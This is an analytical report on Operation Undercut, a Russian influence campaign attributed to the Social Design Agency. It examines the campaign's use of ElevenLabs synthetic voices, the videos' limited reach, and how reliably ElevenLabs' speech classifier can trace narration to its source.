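# Operation Undercut: ElevenLabs voices in a Russian influence campaign

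## The campaign and who ran it

Operation Undercut is a covert Russian campaign that uses short videos and images on social media, mainly to weaken Western support for Ukraine. The security company Recorded Future described it in November 2024 and attributed it to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow firm under US and EU sanctions. It also judged that the operators had voiced many of the videos with commercial AI tools, and named one, ElevenLabs. The attribution to SDA is well supported, although some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Analysts have not settled whether Undercut is a separate campaign or a branch of an older one.

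An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to shape opinion or policy for a sponsor, in this case the Russian government. The campaign used a tool made by ElevenLabs, a company founded in 2022 that sells text-to-speech (software that reads a script aloud in a synthetic voice) and voice cloning (synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person). Insikt Group, which named the operation Undercut, is the research division of Recorded Future, a Boston company that sells threat intelligence to businesses and governments.

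### What the accounts posted

The main source on the campaign is *"Operation Undercut" Shows Multifaceted Nature of SDA's Influence Operations*, published by Recorded Future's Insikt Group on 26 November 2024. It covers more than 500 accounts on several platforms, active since at least December 2023. The analysts found the accounts by tracing identical text, videos and images from one account to the next. They suspected that the network was much larger and that platforms had already removed some of it.

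The operators' main output was video, much of it narrated by a synthetic voice. The accounts also posted images, which typically combined a screenshot of a real article from Politico, Le Monde or The New York Times with a translated quotation and the outlet's logo. The quotation was often genuine but taken out of context, so that one doubtful remark about Ukraine appeared to represent the whole article. To reach people who did not follow the accounts, the operators added hashtags that were trending in the target country. They also posted on 9gag, a meme site based in Hong Kong, and on a similar American site, America's Best Pics and Videos. Most of the 9gag accounts that Insikt Group found were created on 12 June 2024. These may have been replacements, because OpenAI had publicly described part of the 9gag activity two weeks earlier.

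Ukraine was the main subject. The videos and images belittled Western weapons, played up Russian advances and attacked Ukrainian leaders as corrupt. Videos accused at least thirteen Ukrainian officials of spending foreign aid and government money on luxury villas in Europe and the Caribbean. Most of these videos were in French and German, which suggests that the operators were targeting French and German support for aid. Other posts tried to inflame the dispute over Gaza or turn EU member states against Brussels, mocked the Paris Olympics, or claimed that the futures of Ukraine and Israel depended on the 2024 US election.

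### The Social Design Agency

SDA is a public relations company that specialises in election campaigns. Ilya Gambashidze founded it, and its website lists work for the Russian parliament and the interior ministry. A sister company, Structura, handles technology from the building next door. The EU sanctioned both companies in July 2023, and the United States did so on 20 March 2024. In *Treasury Sanctions Actors Supporting Kremlin-Directed Malign Influence Efforts* (2024), the US Department of the Treasury accused them of acting on behalf of the Russian government to run more than 60 websites that imitated real news organisations.

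Those websites belong to Doppelgänger, the campaign for which SDA is best known. Since 2022 its operators have copied the design of outlets such as Der Spiegel, Le Monde and Fox News, published invented articles at look-alike addresses, and spread the links through social media accounts that pose as ordinary locals. In September 2024 the FBI asked a court in Pennsylvania to let it seize 32 of the domains. The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), which supported that request, is the fullest official account of SDA. It includes translated planning papers as exhibits and draws on Gambashidze's notes from at least 20 meetings at Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff, led some of these meetings. In January 2023 Gambashidze wrote, "They are expecting fake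 news from us every day."

This kind of affidavit has to establish only probable cause, a much lower standard than proof at trial. Gambashidze's only reply in it comes from a relative whom FBI agents interviewed, who quoted him as saying: "what they say about me is not completely true."

Twelve days after the Justice Department made the affidavit public, a group of European newsrooms published findings from thousands of leaked SDA files. Recorded Future reports that experts, journalists and US intelligence officials consider the files authentic. The files show writers, designers, editors and cartoonists turning the day's Western news into propaganda and measuring how well it performed. The affidavit and the leak both came out before anyone had used the name Undercut, so Insikt Group had to infer the link between SDA and these accounts.

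### The case for SDA

Recorded Future words its conclusions according to Intelligence Community Directive 203, a US intelligence standard. The directive, published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) as *Analytic Standards* (2015), defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certainly" as 95 to 99 percent. These ranges express how sure the analysts are, not measured error rates. Insikt Group judged that SDA "almost certainly" runs Undercut, but only that Undercut is "likely" distinct from Doppelgänger, which leaves a 20 to 45 percent chance that it is not distinct.

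Cartoons are the most specific evidence linking the campaign to SDA. Undercut accounts on 9gag posted caricatures of President Zelensky, of Uncle Sam, and of Ukraine as a figure in a traditional shirt, all nearly identical to drawings in the leaked files, down to the fonts. Insikt Group concluded that the same artists very likely drew both sets. The same accounts also posted the narrated videos, so the cartoons are evidence of the videos' origin too. "Alisha Benjamin" posted the Zelensky caricature and a video about the dismissal of Ukraine's army chief, and "Caleb Tucker" posted the Uncle Sam drawing and a video urging Germany to leave the EU and NATO.

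Shared drawings do not by themselves prove a shared operator. Doppelgänger sites had already published cartoons in the same style, and Undercut's operators reused other people's work. For example, they reposted a fake video of a Hamas fighter threatening the Olympics that came from CopyCop, a network that Recorded Future ties to Russian military intelligence and not to SDA. The analysts could not tell whether the two groups had coordinated or Undercut's operators had taken the video on their own. The cartoons are still fairly good evidence of a link to SDA, because Insikt Group found them nowhere else in public. Before September 2024, an outsider who wanted to fake the connection would have needed SDA's unpublished drawings or an artist who could draw new ones in the same style.

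The themes match less closely. One SDA plan in the affidavit, "International Conflict Incitement", targeted Germany and France and proposed to escalate tensions inside countries allied with the United States. Undercut accounts promoted the far-right parties AfD and National Rally there, and SDA's leaked papers contain performance targets tied to both parties' polling. A second plan, for Israel, is the least generic match of the three. It also targeted American Jews before the 2024 election, and Undercut often tied Israel's future to that vote. The third, a 26-page plan for Ukraine, lists undermining military and political leaders as its first theme and includes cartoons, memes and video clips among its products, but almost any pro-Kremlin group would attack Zelensky and Western aid.

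Posting times can only show where the operators work, and Recorded Future draws a stronger conclusion from them than they support. Most posts appeared from Monday to Friday between 9 AM and 7 PM GMT, which the analysts called consistent with Russian office hours. That is noon to 10 PM in Moscow, and it fits the waking day of a western European audience at least as well. The accounts were also silent on 7 January, the Orthodox Christmas, and on 9 May, Russia's Victory Day. But each date fell only once in the period the analysts observed. 7 January 2024 was a Sunday, when the accounts posted little anyway, and 9 May 2024 was also Ascension Day, a public holiday in France and Germany.

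The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) published better evidence of a Russian calendar in February 2025, in *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content*. DFRLab followed 24 TikTok accounts that posted videos of the same kind. The accounts posted nothing from 29 December 2024 until 8 January 2025, the length of Russia's New Year break, and otherwise posted on only one weekend. They posted six videos that weekend on Saturday 28 December, which Russia had made an official working day in exchange for the following Monday.

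Insikt Group also cited the close coordination between accounts, but it had found the accounts by looking for identical posts, so it was bound to find some coordination. The remaining evidence comes from OpenAI, which can see how its customers use ChatGPT. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that people behind Doppelgänger had used the chatbot to produce material for 9gag. According to Recorded Future, OpenAI made the connection because the same users were also generating and translating comments to go with known Doppelgänger websites. Insikt Group later recognised the 9gag posts as part of Undercut. This evidence links the operators of the two campaigns and not just their output, so it provides much of the support for "almost certainly". Based on the cartoons and themes alone, "very likely" would be easier to defend.

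### One operation or two

OpenAI's finding also casts doubt on Recorded Future's view that Undercut and Doppelgänger are separate operations. If the same people wrote comments for Doppelgänger's websites and prepared Undercut's posts on 9gag, the two may be a single operation.

Insikt Group distinguishes Undercut from Doppelgänger by how the material reaches its audience. Doppelgänger aims to bring readers to fake websites. Its accounts post disguised links that lead through two stages of intermediate domains, and large numbers of automated accounts amplify the posts. Undercut's operators posted videos and images directly on the platforms, without hidden links, and used almost no artificial amplification outside 9gag. The analysts saw no Undercut account share a link to a Doppelgänger site and no Doppelgänger account promote an Undercut post. Most of Undercut's videos and images also looked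 different from Doppelgänger's and did not appear on its sites.

DFRLab separated Undercut from Doppelgänger differently. Its researchers acknowledged that Undercut "runs in parallel to Doppelganger", but they classified three formats of X posts from December 2024 to February 2025 as Doppelgänger: sets of four captioned images, links to fake websites, and posts with a single video or image. The last format looks very much like Undercut, with AI-sounding narration over stock and war footage and screenshots of articles from Le Figaro. The researchers counted 942 accounts that posted such material and found identical videos on 9gag and America's Best Pics. Some of the X accounts also had older videos, which the researchers recognised as a series that Recorded Future had already tied to Undercut.

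This overlap seems to contradict Insikt Group's claim that the two sets of accounts never mixed, but it may only reflect a difference in labels. An account that posted both a link to a fake website and an Undercut video would contradict the claim directly, but the three posts that DFRLab prints to illustrate its formats come from three different accounts. The four-image posts also appeared at a steady pace for about 20 hours at a time, while the single-video accounts paused at weekends. This suggests two teams, or at least two ways of working, even within data grouped under one name.

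Two teams could still be part of one operation. OpenAI had noticed the same variety of methods and called it "consistent with an operation made up of different functional teams". Recorded Future quotes that phrase to support its own view, but the phrase describes a single operation. SDA's plan for Ukraine, in the US Department of Justice affidavit, is organised in much the same way. It divides the work into monitoring, analysis, content production and content delivery, and lists several delivery channels, from targeted advertising to comment bots to networks of Telegram channels. SDA could have regarded Undercut as one more channel of this kind. Insikt Group uses "operation" to mean a set of accounts and methods that an outsider can track and a platform can remove. That category is useful, but it need not match any division within SDA.

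Whether Undercut counts as part of Doppelgänger also affects how secure its attribution to SDA is. Invoices, meeting notes and plans provide strong evidence that SDA runs Doppelgänger. The more closely Undercut is tied to Doppelgänger, the more of that evidence applies to it. If the two are fully separate, the case for SDA depends much more on a few cartoons. Recorded Future has kept to a position between the two. *Stimmen aus Moskau* (2025), its report on Russian interference before the German election of February 2025, again called Undercut "related to (but distinct from) Doppelgänger". It also found that Undercut's accounts were still posting in German, for the AfD and against Chancellor Olaf Scholz, three months after Recorded Future had exposed them.

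## What AI narration added and how far the videos reached

The synthetic voice in Undercut's videos is a narrator that viewers are not supposed to recognise. It replaces a hired reader, whereas a voice clone imitates a real person to use their authority or to attribute invented statements to an opponent. Recorded Future reports AI voiceovers in the videos that Undercut's operators made, but no voice clones.

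Operation Overload, another Russian campaign, relied heavily on voice clones. Its operators imitate news outlets and public institutions, and they tag journalists and researchers in their posts to waste their time. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, examined 135 items that the campaign posted on X between January and March 2025. According to ISD's *Stolen voices* (2025), roughly 40 percent of the videos combined what looked like real footage of academics, reporters or police officers with AI-generated speech. The operators impersonated academics about four times as often as people in other sectors. ISD attributes this to academics having authority but rarely being recognised by the public, which makes a false voice hard to spot. The same reasoning applies to less prestigious jobs. The BBC's *British 999 call handler's voice cloned by Russian network using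 AI* reports that a scare campaign before Poland's 2025 presidential election used the faked voice of an emergency medical adviser from Preston.

A video of Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, shows how similar the two techniques can be. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* reports that the video opens with real footage of Hutton discussing folklore. It then cuts to a portrait of President Zelensky, and a copy of Hutton's voice calls him a vampire who feeds on the lives of the citizens he sends to war. The university confirmed that the operators had used AI. After the cut, the video has the same form as an Undercut video, with a voice speaking over a still picture, but the audience has just seen Hutton and believes he is still talking.

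Hutton disowned the words, but no one can do the same for an anonymous narrator. A rule against copying people's voices without consent would not apply to a campaign that copies no one's voice.

### Scripts, languages and accents

Recorded Future collected 1,190 videos from a sample of 400 Undercut accounts and found 233 different transcripts, or about five videos per script. The operators therefore got much of their volume by reusing scripts, which required little or no new narration. There may be even fewer separate stories, because a script translated into a second language presumably counts as another transcript. On America's Best Pics, DFRLab found French and German videos with similar pictures and what seemed to be the same narration in translation.

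Recorded Future says a "significant number" of the videos had AI voices, in Russian, English, German, Polish, French and Turkish, but gives no percentage. Humans narrated a minority of the English and Russian videos, and those who narrated in English usually had a Russian accent.

Synthetic narration could have helped the operators by supplying more languages, hiding accents, speeding up production or cutting its cost. The evidence that it supplied more languages is fairly good. Recorded Future mentions human voices in two languages and AI voices in six, as one would expect if the team had its own readers for Russian and English and used software for the rest. This is an inference, since SDA could have hired native speakers of German or Polish. The analysts also found one post with a Hebrew title and a Russian-language video. The team may have been able to write in Hebrew but not narrate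 in it, or someone may have attached the wrong file.

The human readers' Russian accent is documented. In a video attacking Ukraine, such an accent is an obvious giveaway, which a synthetic voice can avoid. Recorded Future did not compare how viewers responded to the two kinds of video, so how much the accent hurt the campaign is undocumented.

There are no direct figures for production times, wages or software costs. The number of scripts suggests that AI narration saved only a modest amount of time. Even if the operators had written all 233 between July and September 2024, the main focus of Recorded Future's account of the themes, they would have needed only two or three recordings a day. A few human readers could manage that, although the whole network was larger than the sample. In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) concluded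 from Undercut and several other operations that AI had made production faster and larger in scale while quality stayed low. They do not give Undercut's rate of production before and after the operators adopted AI, so their finding about speed is based on all the cases together.

The videos' low quality is easier to confirm. For a video belittling the Abrams tanks sent to Ukraine, Undercut's operators screen-recorded a YouTube video and left in both the advertisement that preceded it and a button from the recording software. In a video dubbed into Polish, DFRLab noticed that the picture had been captured from an X account with a Russian-language interface, so the fluent Polish voice did little to disguise the video's origin.

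Since ElevenLabs was probably not the operators' only supplier of voices, losing it would have cost them less than losing synthetic speech altogether.

### An earlier network with a much larger audience

Russian operators had used AI narration on TikTok before anyone described Undercut, and with far greater reach. In December 2023 DFRLab and BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, exposed a network that accused Ukrainian officials of buying villas and luxury cars. DFRLab's *Massive Russian influence operation targeted former Ukrainian defense minister on TikTok* traces the network to a video of 7 July 2023. The video showed photographs of the minister, Oleksii Reznikov, and a villa in Madrid, while an AI voice claimed that his daughter had bought the villa. Other accounts repeated the story with different villas and prices, in at least seven languages. One version received 1.7 million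 views. TikTok removed more than 12,800 accounts, which had a combined total of over 847,000 subscribers and likely hundreds of millions of views.

Undercut's operators later told similar stories about villas, and Recorded Future dates Undercut from at least December 2023, the month the TikTok network was exposed. The shared theme and timing are weak evidence that the same people ran both. TikTok traced the network to Russia but, according to the BBC's *Ukraine war*, was still investigating who was behind it.

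Synthetic voices hid the 2023 network's Russian origin at most temporarily. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) states that neutral-accented narration allowed the network's Russian producers to avoid attribution. But text-to-speech removes an accent without changing the wording, and the BBC found linguistic mistakes typical of Russian speakers, including Russian phrases that do not exist in other languages. The BBC also found links to a website that Meta had already tied to a Russian-linked network.

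The voice alone cannot account for the network's success, since Undercut's operators used the same technique in 2024, sometimes for the same accusations, and attracted almost nobody. The 2023 operators distributed their videos differently, with nearly every account posting only one. TikTok described this tactic as new and aimed at evading detection and manipulating its recommendations. The 2023 operators also exploited a real scandal over the price of food for the Ukrainian army. AI narration also appears in much larger operations. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes more than two dozen channels that combined automated narration with synthetic presenters.

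Voice clones gave Operation Overload no reliable advantage either. Of the 135 items in ISD's sample, only a false report that the US aid agency USAID had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine attracted substantial attention from real users. It passed 4.2 million views after a well-known conspiracy account shared it and other prominent accounts followed. Most of the likes and shares on the campaign's posts came from bots, often within a minute. In all these cases, how a video reached people seems to have mattered more than how it sounded.

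### How far Undercut spread

Recorded Future found very few views, likes or comments from real users on Undercut's content in 2024. On 9gag, the operators upvoted and commented on one another's posts, and many users identified the accounts as fake and Russian.

To rate the campaign's reach, the analysts used the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale* (2020), sorts influence operations into six categories according to where their content travels:

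- Category 1: one community on one platform.
- Category 2: one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category 3: several communities on several platforms.
- Category 4: mainstream media repeat the content.
- Category 5: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
- Category 6: it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

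Recorded Future put Undercut in Category 2 because its accounts were active on several platforms but had no significant audience. An operation can qualify for this category by opening accounts on two sites, even if they attract nobody.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* criticises the scale for missing operations that do not need wide exposure, such as those whose fake personas slowly build relationships within a community. The criticism applies to Overload, whose operators can do harm just by keeping fact-checkers busy, but less to Undercut, whose use of trending hashtags suggests that the operators wanted a large audience.

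Three months after Recorded Future's report, DFRLab published figures that hardly overlap with the report's findings, so the two conflict less than they seem to. The 24 TikTok accounts DFRLab followed had accumulated 8,194,199 views on 1,057 videos, or about 7,750 per video. Recorded Future did not attribute any TikTok activity to Undercut until 2025, and the accounts in DFRLab's sample had posted only fifteen videos between May and September 2024. They posted 229 in November, the month Recorded Future published its report. DFRLab also discussed Undercut and Doppelgänger together, so its total is not a count for Undercut alone.

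Some of the 8.2 million views may not have come from real people. DFRLab found that various accounts had left identical comments in Russian, such as "Did you work on this post for a long time?", under unrelated videos, including some in French. These comments appeared more often on videos with over 100,000 views, which led the researchers to suspect that the operators had bought or manufactured some of the views too. The accounts received about one like for every 37 views, close to the rate for the most popular villa video of 2023, but this doesn't show that the views were real, because anyone who can fake views can probably fake likes. Only TikTok can determine how many of the views were real.

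By June 2025 Undercut's operators were targeting Moldova, which was due to elect a parliament in September, and some of their videos now showed a narrator on screen. Recorded Future's *Russian Influence Assets Converge on Moldovan Elections* (2025) identifies at least four TikTok accounts that posed as Moldovans or other Romanian speakers, such as "Bella Popescu", supposedly a photographer and film editor. Some of the videos very likely used "Aisha", "Elena" and "Marcus", ready-made presenters from the video software company VEED. Such an avatar gives the narration a human face, but it is closer to a voiceover than to a clone because it doesn't imitate someone whose opinion the audience already values.

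The TikTok videos regularly received thousands of views each, and one in which "Popescu" called on President Maia Sandu to resign passed 113,000. TikTok has about 1.18 million adult users in Moldova, according to its advertising tools. The video probably reached less than a tenth of them, because some views would have come from Romanian speakers in other countries, from people watching twice, or from people who found it through general hashtags such as #gaza. About 70 accounts elsewhere on social media posted the same content. Their posts regularly got more than 100 views but no meaningful engagement from a wider audience.

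Recorded Future judged that Undercut had likely improved its engagement since 2024, and credited the move to TikTok rather than the avatars. It kept the campaign in Category 2 because it had recorded no breakout beyond the network. That rating makes sense if breakout means that other communities pick up the content and pass it on, which the analysts did not see. By a looser definition, 113,000 TikTok views could count as a breakout if most of them were genuine. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy saw no apparent traction for the Moldovan material, and engagement only from the network and a set of accounts that amplified it.

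Their study, from November 2025, appears to be the latest public research on Undercut. Reports from 2026 deal with other Russian operations. In February, for example, Euronews (2026) covered a campaign by Matryoshka, another name for Overload, that urged viewers to join a "flash mob against Zelenskyy" on Hollywood Boulevard.

### Views and persuasion

An observer could count how many people turn up to a flash mob, but Undercut's aims, such as making Germans less willing to pay for Ukraine's defence, produce no similarly countable result. A view shows that a video played, but not whether the viewer was a person, watched to the end, lived in the target country or believed it.

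Low engagement is somewhat more informative. A video that hardly anyone saw cannot have changed many minds, so Recorded Future's judgment that Undercut "very likely" had minimal impact on public opinion is reasonable. But Recorded Future estimated that impact from reach and reactions and did not measure opinion itself. People can remember an accusation from a video without reacting to it online. They can also meet the claim somewhere else. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's chatbots repeated a false accusation from an October 2026 video about the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico. Researchers linked that video to Storm-1516, another Russian operation.

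The Breakout Scale does not fill this gap. Nimmo designed it to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. Such changes are hard to measure even for the propagandists. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), by researchers at Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, points out that opinions shift over time and for many reasons at once. It adds that this uncertainty has helped intelligence agencies exaggerate the success of their own operations.

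Reznikov's dismissal in September 2023 shows how hard it is to measure the videos' effect. His daughter told the BBC that the TikTok videos had played a part in it. They may have, since they reached millions of people and she first heard of them because her friends were sharing them. But the defence ministry was also in trouble for buying goods at inflated prices, and Zelensky said the ministry needed "new approaches". Attributing the dismissal to the videos would require knowing whether Reznikov would have kept his job without them. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from SKEMA Publika, a French business school's think tank, argues that researchers studying any influence operation should compare what people did with what they would probably have done without it.

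To isolate the effect of the voice, researchers would need to use the same script and pictures and vary only the sound. Showing Undercut videos to one group and nothing to another would test the script, pictures and narration together. Researchers could randomly assign German or French viewers to versions with the synthetic voice, a native speaker, a reader with a Russian accent, or subtitles and no speech. They could show another group something unrelated, and ask everyone about aid to Ukraine beforehand, immediately afterwards and a few weeks later. Comparing the synthetic voice with the accented reader would show what the software gained for a team without native speakers, and comparing it with the native speaker would show what the team lost by not hiring one.

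Neither Recorded Future nor DFRLab tried to measure how AI narration affected the videos' reach, because they aimed to find the accounts and identify who ran them. Undercut's English videos include both synthetic and Russian-accented voices, but comparing their view counts would not isolate the effect of AI narration unless the scripts, accounts and posting dates also matched.

Even a well-run experiment would not show whether cheap narration let the operators make Polish or Turkish videos that they would otherwise not have made. If it did, its main contribution was those extra videos, each with a small chance of catching on. Estimating that contribution would require knowing how many videos SDA would have produced without synthetic voices and what it would have paid for them.

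## How the voices were traced to ElevenLabs

Recorded Future named SDA and ElevenLabs on separate evidence. The cartoons and OpenAI's customer data help to show who ran the accounts, while a test of the narration can only identify the software that produced it. Specialists call identifying the software source tracing and treat it as a different task from deciding whether a voice is synthetic. It is also less settled. According to *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026), most methods assume a fixed list of known speech systems, although new ones keep appearing.

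### What Recorded Future reported

In its key findings, Recorded Future describes the videos as "very likely produced using several commercial AI tools, including ElevenLabs", which implies a probability of at least 80 percent on the scale it follows. In the technical section, it says only that the operators are "likely" using multiple commercial services, including ElevenLabs, which implies at least 55 percent. It does not explain the difference. The weaker wording is safer to quote because it appears where Recorded Future discusses the voices in detail.

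Both sentences combine the claim that the operators used several services with the claim that ElevenLabs was one of them. The second claim alone is at least as probable as the two together, so if the analysts mainly doubted the claim about other services, they may have been surer of ElevenLabs than either wording suggests. They named no other service and did not say why they thought there were several.

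As evidence, Recorded Future links to the AI Speech Classifier, ElevenLabs' free public tool for recognising its own voices, but it gives no scores, list of clips or test procedure. The statement that its researchers ran the test comes from a December 2024 article on the technology news site TechCrunch, which the Ukrainian site dev.ua summarised. According to dev.ua's *Russia used ElevenLabs AI vote generator to undermine European support for Ukraine*, the researchers submitted the clips to the classifier "and got a match". This is consistent with the link in the original report, but dev.ua's summary omits how many clips they submitted, how many matched, and the scores.

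dev.ua also notes that ElevenLabs supports the languages of the videos. That is weak evidence, since a competitor could support the same ones.

Some coverage left out the uncertainty. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia uses ElevenLabs' AI-generated voices to undermine Western support for Ukraine* (2024) reports that Recorded Future "found" that ElevenLabs was used, without including the word "likely" or mentioning the classifier.

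### How the classifier works

ElevenLabs released the classifier in June 2023. Anyone can upload a recording and get a score for how likely it is that ElevenLabs' software generated it. ElevenLabs said in its launch announcement that the tool scans for "certain detectable characteristics" that its models leave in the audio. It did not say what these are, presumably in part because that would help people remove them.

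ElevenLabs said the tool was over 99 percent accurate on unmodified audio and over 90 percent accurate on audio that had been through a codec (software that compresses sound) or had reverb added. It warned that accuracy falls further with more processing and that adding other audio tracks also affects the result. Both problems could arise with Undercut's videos, because social media platforms compress the videos they host and short videos often have music under the narration.

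ElevenLabs' later documentation, *AI speech classifier*, gives 99 percent precision and 80 percent recall for unmodified files, meaning that 99 percent of the tool's matches are correct and it finds 80 percent of ElevenLabs clips. These figures are hard to reconcile with the launch figure, because a tool that misses a fifth of ElevenLabs clips can be right 99 percent of the time only if those clips make up less than about 5 percent of the test set. The documentation doesn't describe the test, but ElevenLabs may have changed its test set, or the classifier may have become worse at recognising the company's voices as newer models came out.

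The classifier also uses only the first minute of a recording, according to its public page, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier*. If a video opens with music or footage of someone speaking, much of that minute may contain no synthetic speech. A careful analyst would trim the file to start with the narration, but it is not known whether Recorded Future's analysts did this.

Soon after the launch, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, independently tested the classifier on 50 real recordings and 50 made with ElevenLabs (Barrington, Barua and colleagues, 2023, *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection*). They added noise to the recordings and compressed them to varying degrees, and the classifier sorted all 100 correctly. This is encouraging for tracing the Undercut voices because the researchers used AAC compression, which is common in online video. But with only 50 real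 recordings, the false-positive rate could still be up to about 6 percent. The test also used 2023 voices and had no background music.

Barrington and colleagues found that the classifier did not detect synthetic speech from the commercial service Uberduck or from WaveFake, a research collection. They considered this a weakness because their own detector could recognise such speech as fake. But it is an advantage when trying to identify the vendor, because the classifier apparently wasn't treating every artificial voice as an ElevenLabs voice.

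### How much a match proves

How far to trust a match depends on what share of the tested clips came from ElevenLabs. A rough estimate of the classifier's false-positive rate from the published figures requires an assumption about the company's test set. If the set contained 10,000 clips, half of them from ElevenLabs, a classifier with 80 percent recall would find 4,000 of the 5,000 ElevenLabs clips. With 99 percent precision, it would also wrongly match about 40 of the other 5,000, a false-positive rate of about 0.8 percent.

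The table applies the same rates to other batches of 10,000 clips.

| Share of clips from ElevenLabs | Correct matches | False matches | Share of matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 40 | 99% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 61 | 97% |
| 5% | 400 | 77 | 84% |
| 1% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

If only one clip in a hundred is from ElevenLabs, a match from the same classifier is right only about half the time. This result also depends heavily on the assumed mix of clips in the company's test set. Precision of 99 percent would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 7 percent if 90 percent of the test clips were the company's own, but with a rate below 0.1 percent if only 10 percent were.

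The lower rows are probably too pessimistic for Undercut, because the analysts were interested in clips that already sounded synthetic and ElevenLabs was a popular product. Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, told Bloomberg in January 2024 that the ElevenLabs classifier was among the first he checked because so many people used the company's software. But competitors' synthetic voices are the most likely cause of a false match in a batch of synthetic-sounding clips, and ElevenLabs does not say whether its test included any. If the classifier wrongly identified 5 percent of competitors' clips as ElevenLabs, a match in a batch that was one-quarter ElevenLabs would be correct about 84 percent of the time, rather than 97 percent.

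Several matches are much stronger evidence than one if the errors are independent. Suppose the same tool voiced two clips with different scripts, and the initial chance that it was ElevenLabs is 1 percent. With the 0.8 percent false-positive rate, a match on the first clip raises that chance to about 50 percent, and a match on the second raises it to about 99 percent.

The number of clips tested also matters. Recorded Future's sample contained 233 different transcripts. If, for illustration, the analysts had tested one clip for each and none came from ElevenLabs, they should still have expected about two false matches. The chance of at least one false match would have been about 85 percent, and the chance of ten or more would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Recorded Future did not publish how many clips it tested or how many matched, so "got a match" could describe nearly worthless or nearly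 conclusive evidence.

It is hard to justify treating each match as independent evidence. If a competitor's voice happened to resemble an ElevenLabs voice, every clip that used it might match, and shared music or editing could cause the same error in many videos. Copies of the same narration on several accounts add almost no evidence. Matches in different voices and languages would be more convincing because a single coincidence could not easily explain them all.

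A failed match is weaker evidence than a match. Even with unmodified files, the classifier misses one ElevenLabs clip in five. An analyst who began with a 50 percent suspicion of ElevenLabs should still put it at about 17 percent after a non-match. If music and compression had reduced recall to 40 percent, the suspicion should fall only to about 38 percent. If the analysts based their claim that Undercut's operators used several services on clips that did not match, some of those clips may have been ElevenLabs clips that the classifier missed.

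### The Biden robocall

A case from January 2024 shows how much recording quality can matter. Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Bloomberg obtained a recording from the state attorney general's office and ran it through the classifier, which gave it a score of 2 percent (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024, *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account*). In March, the fact-checking site PolitiFact repeated the test with a copy from the same office and also got 2 percent, which the tool labelled "very unlikely" (Tuquero, 2024, *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing*).

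The voice did come from ElevenLabs. Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, later told NBC News that he had made it in under 20 minutes for one dollar.

Pindrop, a company that detects voice fraud, had already correctly traced the Biden robocall to ElevenLabs by another method. Its chief executive, Balasubramaniyan (2024), describes in *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* how the company filtered out silence, noise and music and divided the call into 155 quarter-second segments. Its software compared the traces of synthesis in the call with those of 122 text-to-speech systems and found a 99 percent likelihood that the source was "ElevenLabs or a TTS system using similar components". Pindrop then ran the call through ElevenLabs' own classifier, which gave a score of 84 percent.

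Murphy and colleagues got the same 84 percent when they tested Pindrop's cleaned version. The condition of the recording therefore seems to explain most of the gap between 2 and 84 percent. A moderator in ElevenLabs' support channel indicated that the classifier could recognise the company's audio only in the raw file. The Berkeley test shows that this is not always true, but a phone line removes more of the sound than ordinary video compression does. An Undercut video downloaded from social media is probably harder to recognise than a raw file and easier than a phone call, and music or repeated uploading would make it harder.

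These low scores do not make Recorded Future's reported match less credible, because the robocall was a missed detection, and the finding would be wrong only if Undercut's clips were false matches. Poor audio is a good reason to distrust a non-match. There is less evidence on whether it also causes false matches, although none of the 50 noisy, compressed real recordings in the Berkeley test produced one.

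The two cases differ more in what happened after the match. In the robocall case, Pindrop's comparison supported the classifier's result, and the call's maker then confessed. One unnamed person quoted by Bloomberg said ElevenLabs had also traced the call to its creator and suspended that user's account; the company would not comment on specific incidents. For Undercut, no second laboratory has published an analysis, and neither the operators nor ElevenLabs has publicly confirmed that the voices came from the company's software. A comparison like Pindrop's would help most, because it would test the clips against competing systems and might identify the other services.

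Even a certain match would not prove that SDA had an ElevenLabs account. A contractor could have recorded the narration, or the operators, who are known to have reposted other people's work, could have copied a video that already had an ElevenLabs voice. Customers can also get ElevenLabs speech through other companies. Cloudflare's listing *Eleven v3*, for example, offers developers an ElevenLabs model. That model is newer than the 2024 videos, so the listing does not show that SDA had this option at the time.

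### Newer voices and watermarks

The classifier has not kept up with ElevenLabs' own products. In August 2025, ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page carried a notice that the tool "does not reliably classify" audio from Eleven v3, then a new model. By November 2026, the notice was gone and the page was advertising Eleven v4. But in a help article from August 2026, ElevenLabs calls the classifier a legacy tool that works only with "older ElevenLabs TTS models". The article does not list these models, though v3 and v4 are probably not among them.

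The old classifier is still the relevant tool for the videos that Recorded Future examined in 2024, because those videos predate v3. For Undercut's later videos, such as those about Moldova in 2025, a non-match would be much weaker evidence that the voices did not come from ElevenLabs, because the operators could have switched to a model that the classifier does not recognise.

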